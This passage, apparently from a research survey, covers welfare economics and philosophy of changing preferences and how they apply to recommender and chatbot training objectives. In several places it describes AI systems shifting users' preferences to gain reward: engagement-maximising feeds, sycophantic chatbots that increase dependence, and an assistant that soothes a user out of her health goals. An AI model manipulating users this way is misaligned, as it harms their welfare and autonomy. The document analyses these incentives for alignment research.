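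This gives a usable ranking only if improvements never lead in a circle. Von Weizsäcker rules out circles by requiring preferences to be adaptive, meaning that if a person prefers y to x when she is used to x, she must also prefer y to x once she is used to y. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed tastes always meet this condition. The listener's tastes in the original example also meet it, because she never prefers the option she isn't used to.

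A holidaymaker who longs for the sea when in the mountains and for the mountains when at the sea does not meet the condition, and could go back and forth forever while improving at every step. Derek, who wants to be a poet until he becomes one, doesn't meet it either. People who tire of what they have just had may also fail to meet it, at least for a while.

The condition is not enough by itself. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three options:

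- A person used to X ranks Y first, X second and Z third.
- A person used to Y ranks Z first, Y second and X third.
- A person used to Z ranks X first, Z second and Y third.

Each ranking is consistent, and the preferences are adaptive in his sense. Yet she would move from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X.

To exclude such cases, he adds three assumptions. Small changes in the options or in her tastes must not reverse a strict preference, more of every good must be better under every taste, and the indifference curves of different tastes can cross only in limited ways. He then proves that adaptive preferences rule out circles. Conversely, if there are no circles and a person's long-run demand does not depend on her starting tastes, her preferences must be adaptive. A single function then ranks the options, and she can move from any option to one with a higher value through a sequence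 of improvements. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states the result in the form needed for welfare economics: improvement sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

The assumptions suit goods that people buy in divisible quantities, such as hours of music. They fit poorly when someone chooses between three careers, because there are no intermediate options and the counterexample could apply.

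Von Weizsäcker also gives a shorter proof, which does compare utilities across tastes. It assumes that people get the most utility from an option when they are used to it, so each improvement must raise realised utility. The listener's route through M would then rule out the halved scale, because B would have to yield more than the 7 points that M yields under taste 1. The steps people willingly take could therefore be some evidence of how their scales compare, but only if the assumption is true.

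The welfare interpretation is more doubtful than the mathematics. Pollak argued in the 1970s that a utility function that fits people's long-run demand need not measure their welfare. To link such a function to welfare, von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way, as long as they don't expect to end up where they began. He calls this the Improvement Axiom and considers it a weak assumption that everyday life supports.

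Alice is a counterexample, since she asked her assistant to refuse requests she expected to make later. She might welcome each small relaxation of her diet when it came and still reject the whole series if she could see where it led. A company could also plan such a series to save money. If jazz were cheaper to license, the music service could offer M first and B a few months later, and every listener who accepted both changes would be better off by von Weizsäcker's standard.

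He is not very worried about this kind of influence. He praises "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would have voted against but later approve of. But the listener would approve of A if she never tried B, and of B after trying it, so her approval after the launch is weak evidence that the launch was an improvement.

### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a more cautious approach and rely only on comparisons that always come out the same way. They define x as unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold for every choice that counts, whatever the other options and conditions.

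The listener chooses A under taste 1 and B under taste 2. If both choices count, neither A P* B nor B P* A holds, so the relation does not rank A and B. Suppose there is also an option C, a talk radio service worth 2 points under both tastes. She never chooses C when A or B is available, so A and B are both unambiguously better than C. An adviser who used this relation would tell her to avoid C but could not help her choose between A and B.

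Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, even if the choices behind it are quite irregular. They also prove that P* ranks the most pairs of all the criteria that never overrule a choice. If every set of options can arise under every condition, and the choices under each condition fit some utility function, then x P* y means that all of the person's "selves", one for each condition, get more utility from x than from y. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective for AI systems that relies on a similar unanimity. Unanimity doesn't require comparing utility between selves, because each self compares options only on her own scale.

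The relation P* may rank almost all options if tastes don't change much. Suppose each hour of classical music is worth 1 point to a listener and each hour of jazz is worth d points, where d depends on her taste. She is choosing between two packages, one with 10 hours of each and the other with 11 hours of classical and 8.5 hours of jazz. If d varies only between 0.9 and 1.1, she always prefers the first package, by 0.35 to 0.65 points. If d can fall to 0.5, she sometimes prefers the second, and P* no longer ranks them. P* is therefore least informative when tastes change a lot, which is when people would most want guidance.

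Inconsistent answers, like those in the kidney experiment, are also a problem because a single reversed choice removes a ranking under P*. A company that applied the relation directly to its logs could therefore rank very few pairs.

Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those a person made after someone confused or manipulated her. This solves the problem of slips, but it can also determine which option counts as better. A is better than B if the analyst excludes the choices made under taste 2 because the jazz service induced that taste, but B is better if the analyst instead excludes those made under taste 1 because the listener knew little about jazz. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state such exclusions openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria. They also accept that choices alone can't settle some disputes. If a person decides one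 way in advance and the other way in the moment, one analyst may trust the first decision because she was calmer, while another trusts the second because she could feel what was at stake.

The analyst must also decide whether taste is a condition of the choice or part of the thing chosen. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the decision for the person. A car would keep its colour, so colour is a feature of the car. The moment at which she decides would no longer apply, so it is a condition of her choice, which they call an ancillary condition. They treat hunger as a state that matters for welfare in its own right, and would describe a meal plan by what she eats in each state of hunger.

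Taste affects both how the listener chooses and how she experiences the music. If the analyst includes taste in the description of the options, she is choosing between "classical music with taste 1" and "jazz with taste 2". She may have a preference between these, which would be a meta-preference, and it might stay the same after her taste in music changed. But the more the analyst includes in the description, the fewer choices he can learn from. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if the description included every feature, each option would appear in only one decision.

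### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

The economist Robert Sugden gives up measuring how well people's preferences are satisfied. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he explains that the failures of rational choice theory seem systemic to him, and that the best account of how people decide may not need the concept of coherent preferences. His alternative, first set out in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), is that more opportunity is better for a person than less, whatever she prefers. In a review of Sugden's *The Community of Advantage*, Godden explains that Sugden defends this view because it treats people as responsible agents.

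Under this criterion, being able to choose between A and B is better for the listener than having only A or only B. A change in her tastes doesn't alter this ranking, because the criterion does not refer to them. The criterion also doesn't rank having only A against having only B. If a year of jazz meant permanently losing access to the classical service, that would count as a loss even if she no longer wanted the service. Adding the missing drama to the streaming catalogue would likewise have counted as an improvement even after the user had stopped wanting it.

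Sugden is mainly concerned with whole markets. In a 2004 paper, he models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who need not be rational, and shows that its equilibrium satisfies the criterion. The criterion is less useful for judging a recommender, because a service can carry every kind of music and still steer everyone towards jazz. Under the criterion, an extra option also never counts as a loss, even if it is designed to be hard to resist, which is difficult to accept in Alice's case.

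*Taking psychology seriously* argues that Sugden's criterion is a step in the right direction but makes too little use of psychology. The paper draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people have basic needs to feel that they are acting of their own accord, to be good at things and to be close to others. Having more options may or may not help meet any of these needs.

### Preferences as evidence

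The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks a person's preferences are evidence of what is good for her, but that satisfying them is not what makes her life go well. He considers them good evidence when she is thinking of her own interests, knows the relevant facts and judges well.

This removes the apparent paradox in the example, because the listener's welfare need not change whenever her taste does. Her two tastes become two opinions about a single question, and an analyst can decide how much weight to give each without putting them on a common scale, for example by asking which is better informed. Taste 1 is based on a few hours of listening to jazz and taste 2 on a year, which is a reason to give taste 2 more weight. If the service had produced taste 2 by flattering her for every jazz track she played, that would be a reason to give it less.

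The drawback is that preferences can be evidence of welfare only if someone has an idea of what welfare is. Hausman thinks people can often rely on commonplace beliefs about what makes lives better, without a complete theory. That seems reasonable for Alice, because hardly anyone doubts that her health matters to her welfare. But if the only reason to listen to jazz is that one likes it, it's less clear what the two opinions about music could be right or wrong about.

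Ruan goes further and assesses systems by what they add to people's lasting capacity to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Gains along one dimension can't make up for a critical shortfall along another, so no amount of enjoyment would compensate for a collapse in a user's health. Ruan deliberately gives no formula for combining the dimensions. If classical music and jazz do equally little for the listener's health, relationships and agency, the approach gives no basis for preferring either, although it does give grounds for objecting to a service that made her dependent on it.

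### Past desires and lives as people live them

Philosophers have mostly approached the problem from the point of view of the person making the choice. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has recently lost all interest in music and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Most people would tell her to study physics.

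That advice is awkward for anyone who thinks a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires, with every period counting equally. Blandine wanted to be a musician for far longer than she has wanted to be a physicist. Derek Parfit pressed this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a similar case of an abandoned ambition to write poetry. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Somebody who plans to swim this afternoon usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. If she loses the desire, it no longer gives her a reason to swim. But a youthful ambition may not have been conditional in this way, and Parfit asks whether it then still gives the older person any reason to act. If it does, a welfare measure has to count people's past desires, and if it doesn't, anyone proposing the measure has to explain why future desires should count when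 past ones do not.

Krister Bykvist's 2006 paper *Prudence for Changing Selves* examines how choices shape preferences. It describes someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. She will regret either choice, unlike the listener, who will be content with either. Bykvist argues that what she ought to do for her own sake does not depend on how she would have felt about a life she never leads.

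In the listener's case, this removes the 4 points that taste 1 gives to B and the 3 points that taste 2 gives to A, because she would not have those tastes while living with those options. That leaves 6 points for a year of classical music and 8 for a year of jazz. This approach can rank the two options where P* cannot, but the ranking again depends on the common scale.

It also has trouble with Alice, who ends up satisfied with her unhealthy routine. If only her attitude to the life she is leading matters, her original horror at that life doesn't count. A defender could reply that poor health will eventually make her less satisfied, or that her contentment depends on a false belief. Either may well be true, but neither explains what would be wrong if she remained content and well informed.

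### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves who have different values and must reach a joint decision. The joint utility of an option is a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves would assign to it. Leaving past selves aside for now, let α be the weight of the listener's present self and 1 − α the weight of her later self:

A: 6α + 6(1 − α) = 6

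B: 4α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 4α

B scores higher if α is below one half. In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She would always value the conservation job at 5. She now values the police job at 3, but would value it at 10 once it had changed her. She should join the police if the weight on her present self's values is below 5/7.

On the halved scale, B scores 4α + 4(1 − α) = 4, which is below 6 for every weight. Pettigrew's method therefore needs utilities that are comparable across selves, and he examines several ways of getting them. Under the zero–one rule, each self's worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1. If A and B were the only options, the listener would then get a realised satisfaction of 1 from either. The rule also treats a self who hardly cares what she listens to in the same way as one who cares a great deal.

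Another approach is to use fixed points, as thermometers use the freezing and boiling points of water. Suppose both selves care equally about a bad toothache and equally about a good night's sleep. If these score 0 and 5 under both tastes, the scores need no adjustment. If they score 0 and 5 under taste 1 but 0 and 10 under taste 2, the taste 2 scores need halving. Survey researchers similarly ask everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary person, to find out who uses the scale more generously. Both methods require the assumption that the change in taste didn't affect people's attitude to the reference points. This is plausible for toothache and a changed taste in jazz, but less so for an experience that changes a person's whole outlook.

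A second difficulty, which Pettigrew attributes to Hild, is that the method's advice can depend on how finely one describes the options. Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His later selves tend to place more value on whichever kind of child they have come to expect. If he describes the outcome only as "being Sophie's parent", every self gives it 2 points, compared with 1 for not adopting. If he distinguishes the two kinds of child, adopting averages 0 and not adopting still scores 1. He responds that the description must include everything that any of his past, present or future selves would care about. A designer could rarely be sure of including everything that a user's future selves would care about.

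The weights matter even more than the level of detail. Pettigrew, following Parfit, argues that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. This offers some protection against being transformed, because a future self with very different values counts for less in the decision whether to become her. Changing in small steps may weaken that protection. After some months with M, the listener is closer to taste 2 than she was at the start, and can reasonably give it more weight.

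Past selves can also have a claim under what Pettigrew calls the Beneficiary Principle, by which someone who justly benefits from her past selves' sacrifices owes their preferences some weight. Suppose the listener went without holidays in her thirties to save for her old age. In her seventies she prefers jazz, but she has some obligation to consider the orchestra that her younger self hoped to support. The obligation grows with the size of the sacrifice. It disappears if the younger self saved only to put her successor in her debt, since Pettigrew would call that an investment rather than a sacrifice. Robert Nozick objected to related principles about groups of people, arguing that nobody can thrust a book on a stranger and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that people have some obligations they never agreed to, and that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it.

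Burri (2022), in a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that Pettigrew's account gives people much practical guidance. Rationality, on this account, requires only that the weights add up to one, so almost any choice can be rational. Pettigrew's further advice about closeness also seems to justify too much. In one example, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity now, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to his present self favours the charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, whose values will change in the opposite direction, and for whom the same reasoning favours the portraits. Burri thinks that the moral quality of the two sets of values may reasonably affect their weights. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, but then most of the guidance comes from the moral judgement. Burri still recommends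 the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

An AI assistant would have a further problem with the weights. Pettigrew's theory is for a person making her own decision, so she sets the weights when she decides. An assistant acts for her over months or years, and if closeness determines the weights, a listener who has come to love jazz will set them differently than she did when she first subscribed. Carroll and colleagues compare the choice between a person's tastes with the problem of combining different people's preferences, and note that an AI system's influence makes the choice harder. The music service decides whether the self with taste 2 will ever exist, whereas the candidates' policies in an election don't usually determine who the voters are.

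### When the later taste is unknown

All these calculations assume that the listener knows in advance that she would come to value jazz at 8. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know in advance how they will value the outcomes of some of their most important choices, such as whether to become a parent. They have to go through the experience to find out what it is like, and it may also change what they care about.

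Pettigrew answers that a person can treat her future values like any other uncertainty. If the listener thought B equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 points to her later self, its expected value to that self would be 5. She should then choose A, which is worth 6, if she gives all the weight to her later self. She can estimate the probabilities from other people's experience. Paul replies that there is something inauthentic about basing such a personal decision on statistics about strangers. This objection seems strong for parenthood but weak for a music subscription. However, a recommender does make its predictions from such statistics, using records of people who resembled the user before their own tastes changed.

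Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later applied these ideas to nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Sunstein had defended nudges that make people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein point out that a nudge can change the person who does the judging. Whether the music service makes classical music or jazz the default, its listeners will be glad of the default they were given, so either policy passes Sunstein's test.

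A randomised trial would not solve the problem. The service could give half its new users each default and ask them a year later how satisfied they were. Averages of 6 and 8 would show that the defaults affected what people reported, but not that the jazz group was better off, because the two groups might be using different scales. Showing no default and asking each listener to choose for herself may be the most respectful policy, but it still favours taste 1, because she will choose with that taste and pick A.

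## Replacing immediate feedback with considered judgement

People's choices on a feed often don't reflect what they want. They stay up scrolling, for example, and regret it the next morning. Researchers have therefore looked for more considered judgements, such as users' survey answers, their decisions about whether to come back, and their evaluations once they have seen how things turned out. These judgements can correct for impulse, but the system may already have changed what users want.

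### Longer sessions, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host won't refill it. A host who considers only how much guests eat will refill it either way. The paper's model assumes that the company only wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading what users do.

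Each user in the model has two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. She sees one item after another, and four numbers describe her session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2;
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time;
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more;
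- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item before system 2 can step in.

The researchers call p the content's moreishness. While system 2 is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. Once system 2 has had enough, the session continues until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

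expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected utility is negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company tries increasingly moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
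| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

The company would see sessions double in length while the benefit to the user fell to zero. If the content were slightly more moreish, the company's most engaged user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

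Session length alone isn't enough to tell that this is happening. Sessions also last eight items if p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, because system 2 remains interested for longer, but the user's utility is then 8 instead of 2. Some moreishness can also help the user. Suppose more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that v equals 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases session length from 5 to 6 items and utility from 5 to 6. Raising p further lowers utility, which reaches zero when sessions last nearly 14 items.

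The model describes a conflict within a person whose preferences stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it leaves out a feature of addiction, which is that past consumption changes how much someone enjoys later consumption. Separating impulse from judgement doesn't help if the feed has altered the judgement. If a feed narrowed the user's tastes until v rose from 2 to 3, with p at 0, her utility would double from 5 to 10, just as it would if v had risen because she had learned to appreciate difficult films.

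### Asking people which posts they want

A survey is the most direct way to get a considered answer. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used one to study Twitter's ranking algorithm before the site became X. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

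The differences between the two sets, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

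Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, engagement and stated preferences conflicted. Across all topics, participants slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so the study doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking generally gives people what they say they don't want.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of political tweets as before. Milli and colleagues caution that the pool was small and that the engagement algorithm had picked half of it. In a variant, they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the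 less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgement as well as the users'.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm favoured when selecting from those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

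The kind of engagement a company counts may explain part of the mismatch. Likes and reposts fitted people's values, but replies did so much less well, possibly because people reply to posts they want to argue with. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A company might therefore get closer to its users' values by reweighting signals it already has. But the evidence on individual behaviour is thin. It covers only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the explanation causally.

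Neither kind of survey solves the problem of induced preference shifts. If years of scrolling have given someone a taste for angry politics, she will say that she wants it. Ranking by her answers still optimizes for real-time reward, though the survey measures it better. The comparison with a newest-first feed has the same limitation, since the algorithm influences which accounts people follow, as the later experiment on X found.

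Basic values may be harder for a feed to change. Kanwal and Tran cite research that treats them as enduring orientations, but values don't determine what someone does in a particular case. Knowing that a user values caring is little help in choosing which of two cookery videos to show her.

### Waiting for the user to come back

Surveys reach few users, and answers are much rarer than clicks, but return visits are plentiful. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, system 1 can prolong a session but only system 2 can start one, so a decision to come back should be better evidence of considered utility than the length of the last session. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. According to the preprint of Milli and colleagues' study, their recommender assesses whether recommendations fit users' reflective preferences by modelling when users return. It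 uses a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) contains a simple model of this kind. A user visits more often if the utility of what she consumed exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often if it falls below that rate. Suppose the decay rate is 5 points, and two people each watch eight items. One gets 8 points of utility from her session and starts visiting more often. The other gets 2 and visits less often, although their sessions looked identical.

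The inference depends on people adjusting gradually. If they came back whenever they expected any benefit, both users would return equally often until one of them quit. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* also allows for interest that declines with heavy use, so someone may stay away for a week because she has had enough for now, without regretting anything.

Habit and dependency also bring people back. In the four-week chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. If they acted on that wish, a system that inferred utility from return visits would count them as satisfied. Training on return visits also extends the optimisation horizon from one session to many, which gives the system more time to gain reward from changing a user. This signal can correct for an evening of mindless scrolling, but it is poor protection against a system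 that makes people dependent on it.

### Judging advice after its consequences

Delaying feedback has another advantage for chatbots, because much of the effect of advice comes after the conversation. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably busy may be reasonable, but repeating it over weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Ratings of individual answers would not reflect that harm.

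Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could capture such effects:

- The cheapest scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict later outcomes.
- A more expensive one uses a model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out from its early part, so that training can reward progress along the way.
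- The most expensive compares whole conversations by their results, for example by preferring those that people regret less. This requires follow-up questions days or weeks later.

A developer could avoid the wait by simulating the consequences. For example, if a chatbot advises someone to leave her job, a language model could write a plausible account of her next six months for a rater to read before judging the advice. A confident but careless plan would then no longer benefit from being rated before its problems appear. However, the rating is only as reliable as the simulation. If the simulator overestimates how well the plan will go in the same way the chatbot did, the rater will approve the chatbot's mistakes.

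Real and simulated hindsight also differ in who judges. Six months after Alice's assistant began soothing her, Alice has no regrets, so she gives the assistant a high score in a follow-up survey, as final reward would. A rater who only reads about those six months hasn't lived through them, so she may be as horrified as the original Alice.

However, not having gone through the change also makes the rater a poor judge of changes that people appreciate only after living through them. If she dislikes jazz, reading that a listener came to love it won't make her love it. Simulated hindsight judged by an unchanged person therefore resembles initial reward with better information. If the developer instead asks a language model to answer as the changed Alice, the change affects the verdict again.

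### Fixing the judge in advance

A designer can avoid relying on a changed user by choosing one evaluative state, θ*, and using it to score every step:

Privileged reward = Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

θ* might represent Alice when she is calm and well informed, or the person she would like to be. Initial reward is the special case in which θ* is the state she starts in, but θ* can also be a state she never reaches. Nothing the system does to the user alters the function that scores it.

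This can prevent the lock-in that initial reward causes when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist. If θ* is natural Bob, doing nothing for three steps scores 30 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −300, so the system leaves him alone and he recovers. For Diana, the designer could choose the energetic version, and the trainer would then nudge her to exercise. The two cases have identical payoffs, but the designer can treat them differently through the choice of θ*.

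The system pursues a badly chosen θ* just as effectively as a good one. If θ* is Bob's preferences after he has been influenced, the system shows him conspiracy theories forever. Privileged reward can also create an influence incentive, since the system may have to change the user to get results that score well under θ*. If θ* is ambitious Derek's preferences, the system would still push him into a life of poetry that he hates. An idealised Derek who understood this might object, but idealised people can't give feedback, so a developer has to guess what they would say.

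Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that calling the privileged preferences "informed" hides the important decision, which is what counts as full information and which conditions make a choice unrepresentative. That decision can't be derived from the preferences themselves, and neither can Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to side with system 2. Siding with system 2 is easy to accept when the impulse being overruled is just to eat more chips, but it would be harder to accept in the case of someone who, when she thinks ahead, resents every hour she doesn't spend working.

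### Scoring the change itself

Bob and Diana could help with this choice by saying beforehand which changes they would welcome. The simplest way to use such meta-preferences is to add a score for each transition between evaluative states:

Σ [R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) + M(θ_t, θ_t+1)]

M is the score the user gives, in advance, to moving from one state to the next. Under real-time reward, influencing either Bob or Diana scores 100 points over three steps, and doing nothing scores 30. Suppose Bob gives −200 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and Diana gives 20 to becoming someone who exercises. Adding these scores brings the total for influencing Bob to −100 and for influencing Diana to 120, so the system influences Diana but not Bob.

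The protection doesn't last, because Bob incurs the penalty only once, while each further step adds 90 points to the advantage of influencing him. After five steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 50. A larger penalty would only delay the point at which influencing him scores higher.

Kanwal and Tran avoid this trade-off by treating meta-preferences as limits that no gain can buy off. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system maximises its estimate of the user's well-being but may use only policies that meet conditions on how she changes. They suggest five:

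- Inner coherence limits the total conflict between the layers of her preferences, from short-term wants to abstract values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events when she looks back on it at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences may depart from the course they would have taken under a comparison policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that, on average, factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow.
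- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep her options open, especially when it is unsure what she wants.

Most of these criteria have a formula. Reflective endorsement, for example, requires D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is the whole history, θ_T is the user's final evaluative state, D measures her dissatisfaction, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

Soothed Alice shows how the conditions could fail to protect a user. Her appetite conflicted with her goals when she first asked for help, but now they agree, so her inner coherence has improved. She also endorses the change, because it affected the state from which she judges it. Epistemic integrity protects her if the assistant convinced her that her illness was minor, but not if she knows the facts and has stopped caring. Empowerment might count against the assistant, since poor health limits her options,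 but Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for it. The remaining condition, bounded influence, depends on the choice of comparison policy.

Kanwal and Tran mention the alternative of checking a user's endorsement at several points. This would capture the first Alice's horror, but it would also capture tired Diana's resentment of a trainer she later thanks. The rule about beliefs could also be too strict, because a teacher's simplification may introduce an error that a later lesson corrects.

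Kanwal and Tran present the conditions as one possible set. They do not specify the measurements or tolerances, and they report no test on a working system. Their main contribution is to require a designer to state which changes are acceptable, which an ordinary learned objective leaves implicit.

### Looking at the reasons for a change

None of the five conditions directly concerns why the user changed. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons for a change with "thick" models of value, which record people's reasons as well as their rankings. A value can then count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in another value or reconciles two values that conflict. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as ways of respecting the person she is talking to, which helps her decide when each should take priority.

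Suppose Alice relaxes her diet because she realises that her strict rules ignored how much she values meals with friends. Her new outlook corrects an omission in the old one. If she relaxes it because the assistant kept telling her not to worry, she has no comparable reason, even though her diet and her satisfaction may be the same. Asking whether she has such a reason is therefore a better test of the change's legitimacy than asking whether she is happy with it.

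A persuasive chatbot could still supply the missing reason by talking about meals with friends until Alice sincerely gave that as her explanation. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation among their open questions, and acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

One method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, collects judgements from many people. In an interview conducted by a language model, participants describe what they would pay attention to when deciding a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one of the resulting values to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

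That figure suggests that people would receive such a process well, but it doesn't show that the process can detect manipulation. Using many judges helps here, because a system can't win their approval by changing a single user. The disadvantage is that strangers would then decide whether that user's change of mind was an improvement.

### Whether designers would choose users' values

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider of language models offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and could choose among a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. Providers would keep the usual training for tasks such as coding and summarising. The paper cites experiments in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice without becoming better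 off, and in which sycophantic chatbots increased dependence. These results are good reasons to doubt that models should be trained for users' approval, but they don't show that training for well-being would do better.

Critics object that any measure of well-being contains contested values, so a company that trains for it would be imposing its own. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, hear the reasons for any pushback, and be able to overrule it. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit these choices. They point out that the alternative is to keep optimising for engagement and other convenient proxies, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking. This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks approval is neutral, but the company must still defend the measure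 it chooses.

Edelman and colleagues answer the charge differently, by comparing a thick model to a grammar, which constrains the form of what people say but leaves the content to them. But rules about form also exclude some of what people might say. On one account they discuss, acquiring wealth doesn't count as a value because it is only a means to something else. Software built on that account would exclude it even for someone who considers it a value. Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values from mere tastes, which may help with Alice's diet but not with the choice between classical music and jazz.

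The right to overrule the system is the strongest protection against imposed values, but it also means the system can't hold users to their earlier goals. Alice originally asked her assistant to refuse her future requests. A coach she can overrule will remind her of her goals but still order the burger if she insists. Users also have to choose a coach in the first place, and the people who most want a chatbot to agree with them are probably the least likely to do so.

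The choice of well-being measure also matters. For evaluation, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and outcomes specific to the user's problem. Soothed Alice would probably score well on the questionnaire. Her blood tests would show the decline in her health, but a system that held her to her original health goals could cause lock-in if she later had good reason to change them. A company could collect both kinds of evidence and ask her about any growing gap between them. Keeping that gap out of the training score would be safer, since a system could close it by persuading her to drop her health goals.

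## Limiting influence against a baseline

A designer who can't decide which of Alice's preferences her assistant should serve can still ask how much the assistant has changed them. Several proposed remedies compare the user's preferences with a baseline, such as her initial preferences or those she would have developed without the system, and penalise or forbid departures from it.

### Predicting what a new feed would do

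Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that companies forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. A company's logs don't record preferences, so the researchers infer them from users' choices. They assume that users choose according to Boltzmann rationality, adjusted for how common each kind of item is in the list.

They then train a neural network on the logs to predict each user's next pick. The network estimates the user's current preferences from her history, and the choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction. To predict well late in a history, the network has to learn how earlier items changed users' preferences, without being given a formula for this.

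The researchers test a new recommender by using the network in place of the user. The recommender produces a list, and the researchers sample a choice from the network's prediction. They add the list and the choice to the history, then repeat the process. They average many runs to get a forecast for the whole population.

Existing users are harder to model because the old recommender has already influenced them. The researchers train another network to estimate a user's original preferences from her later choices, then simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different feed. The experiment on X suggests this step matters, because switching the algorithm off did not undo its effect on opinions.

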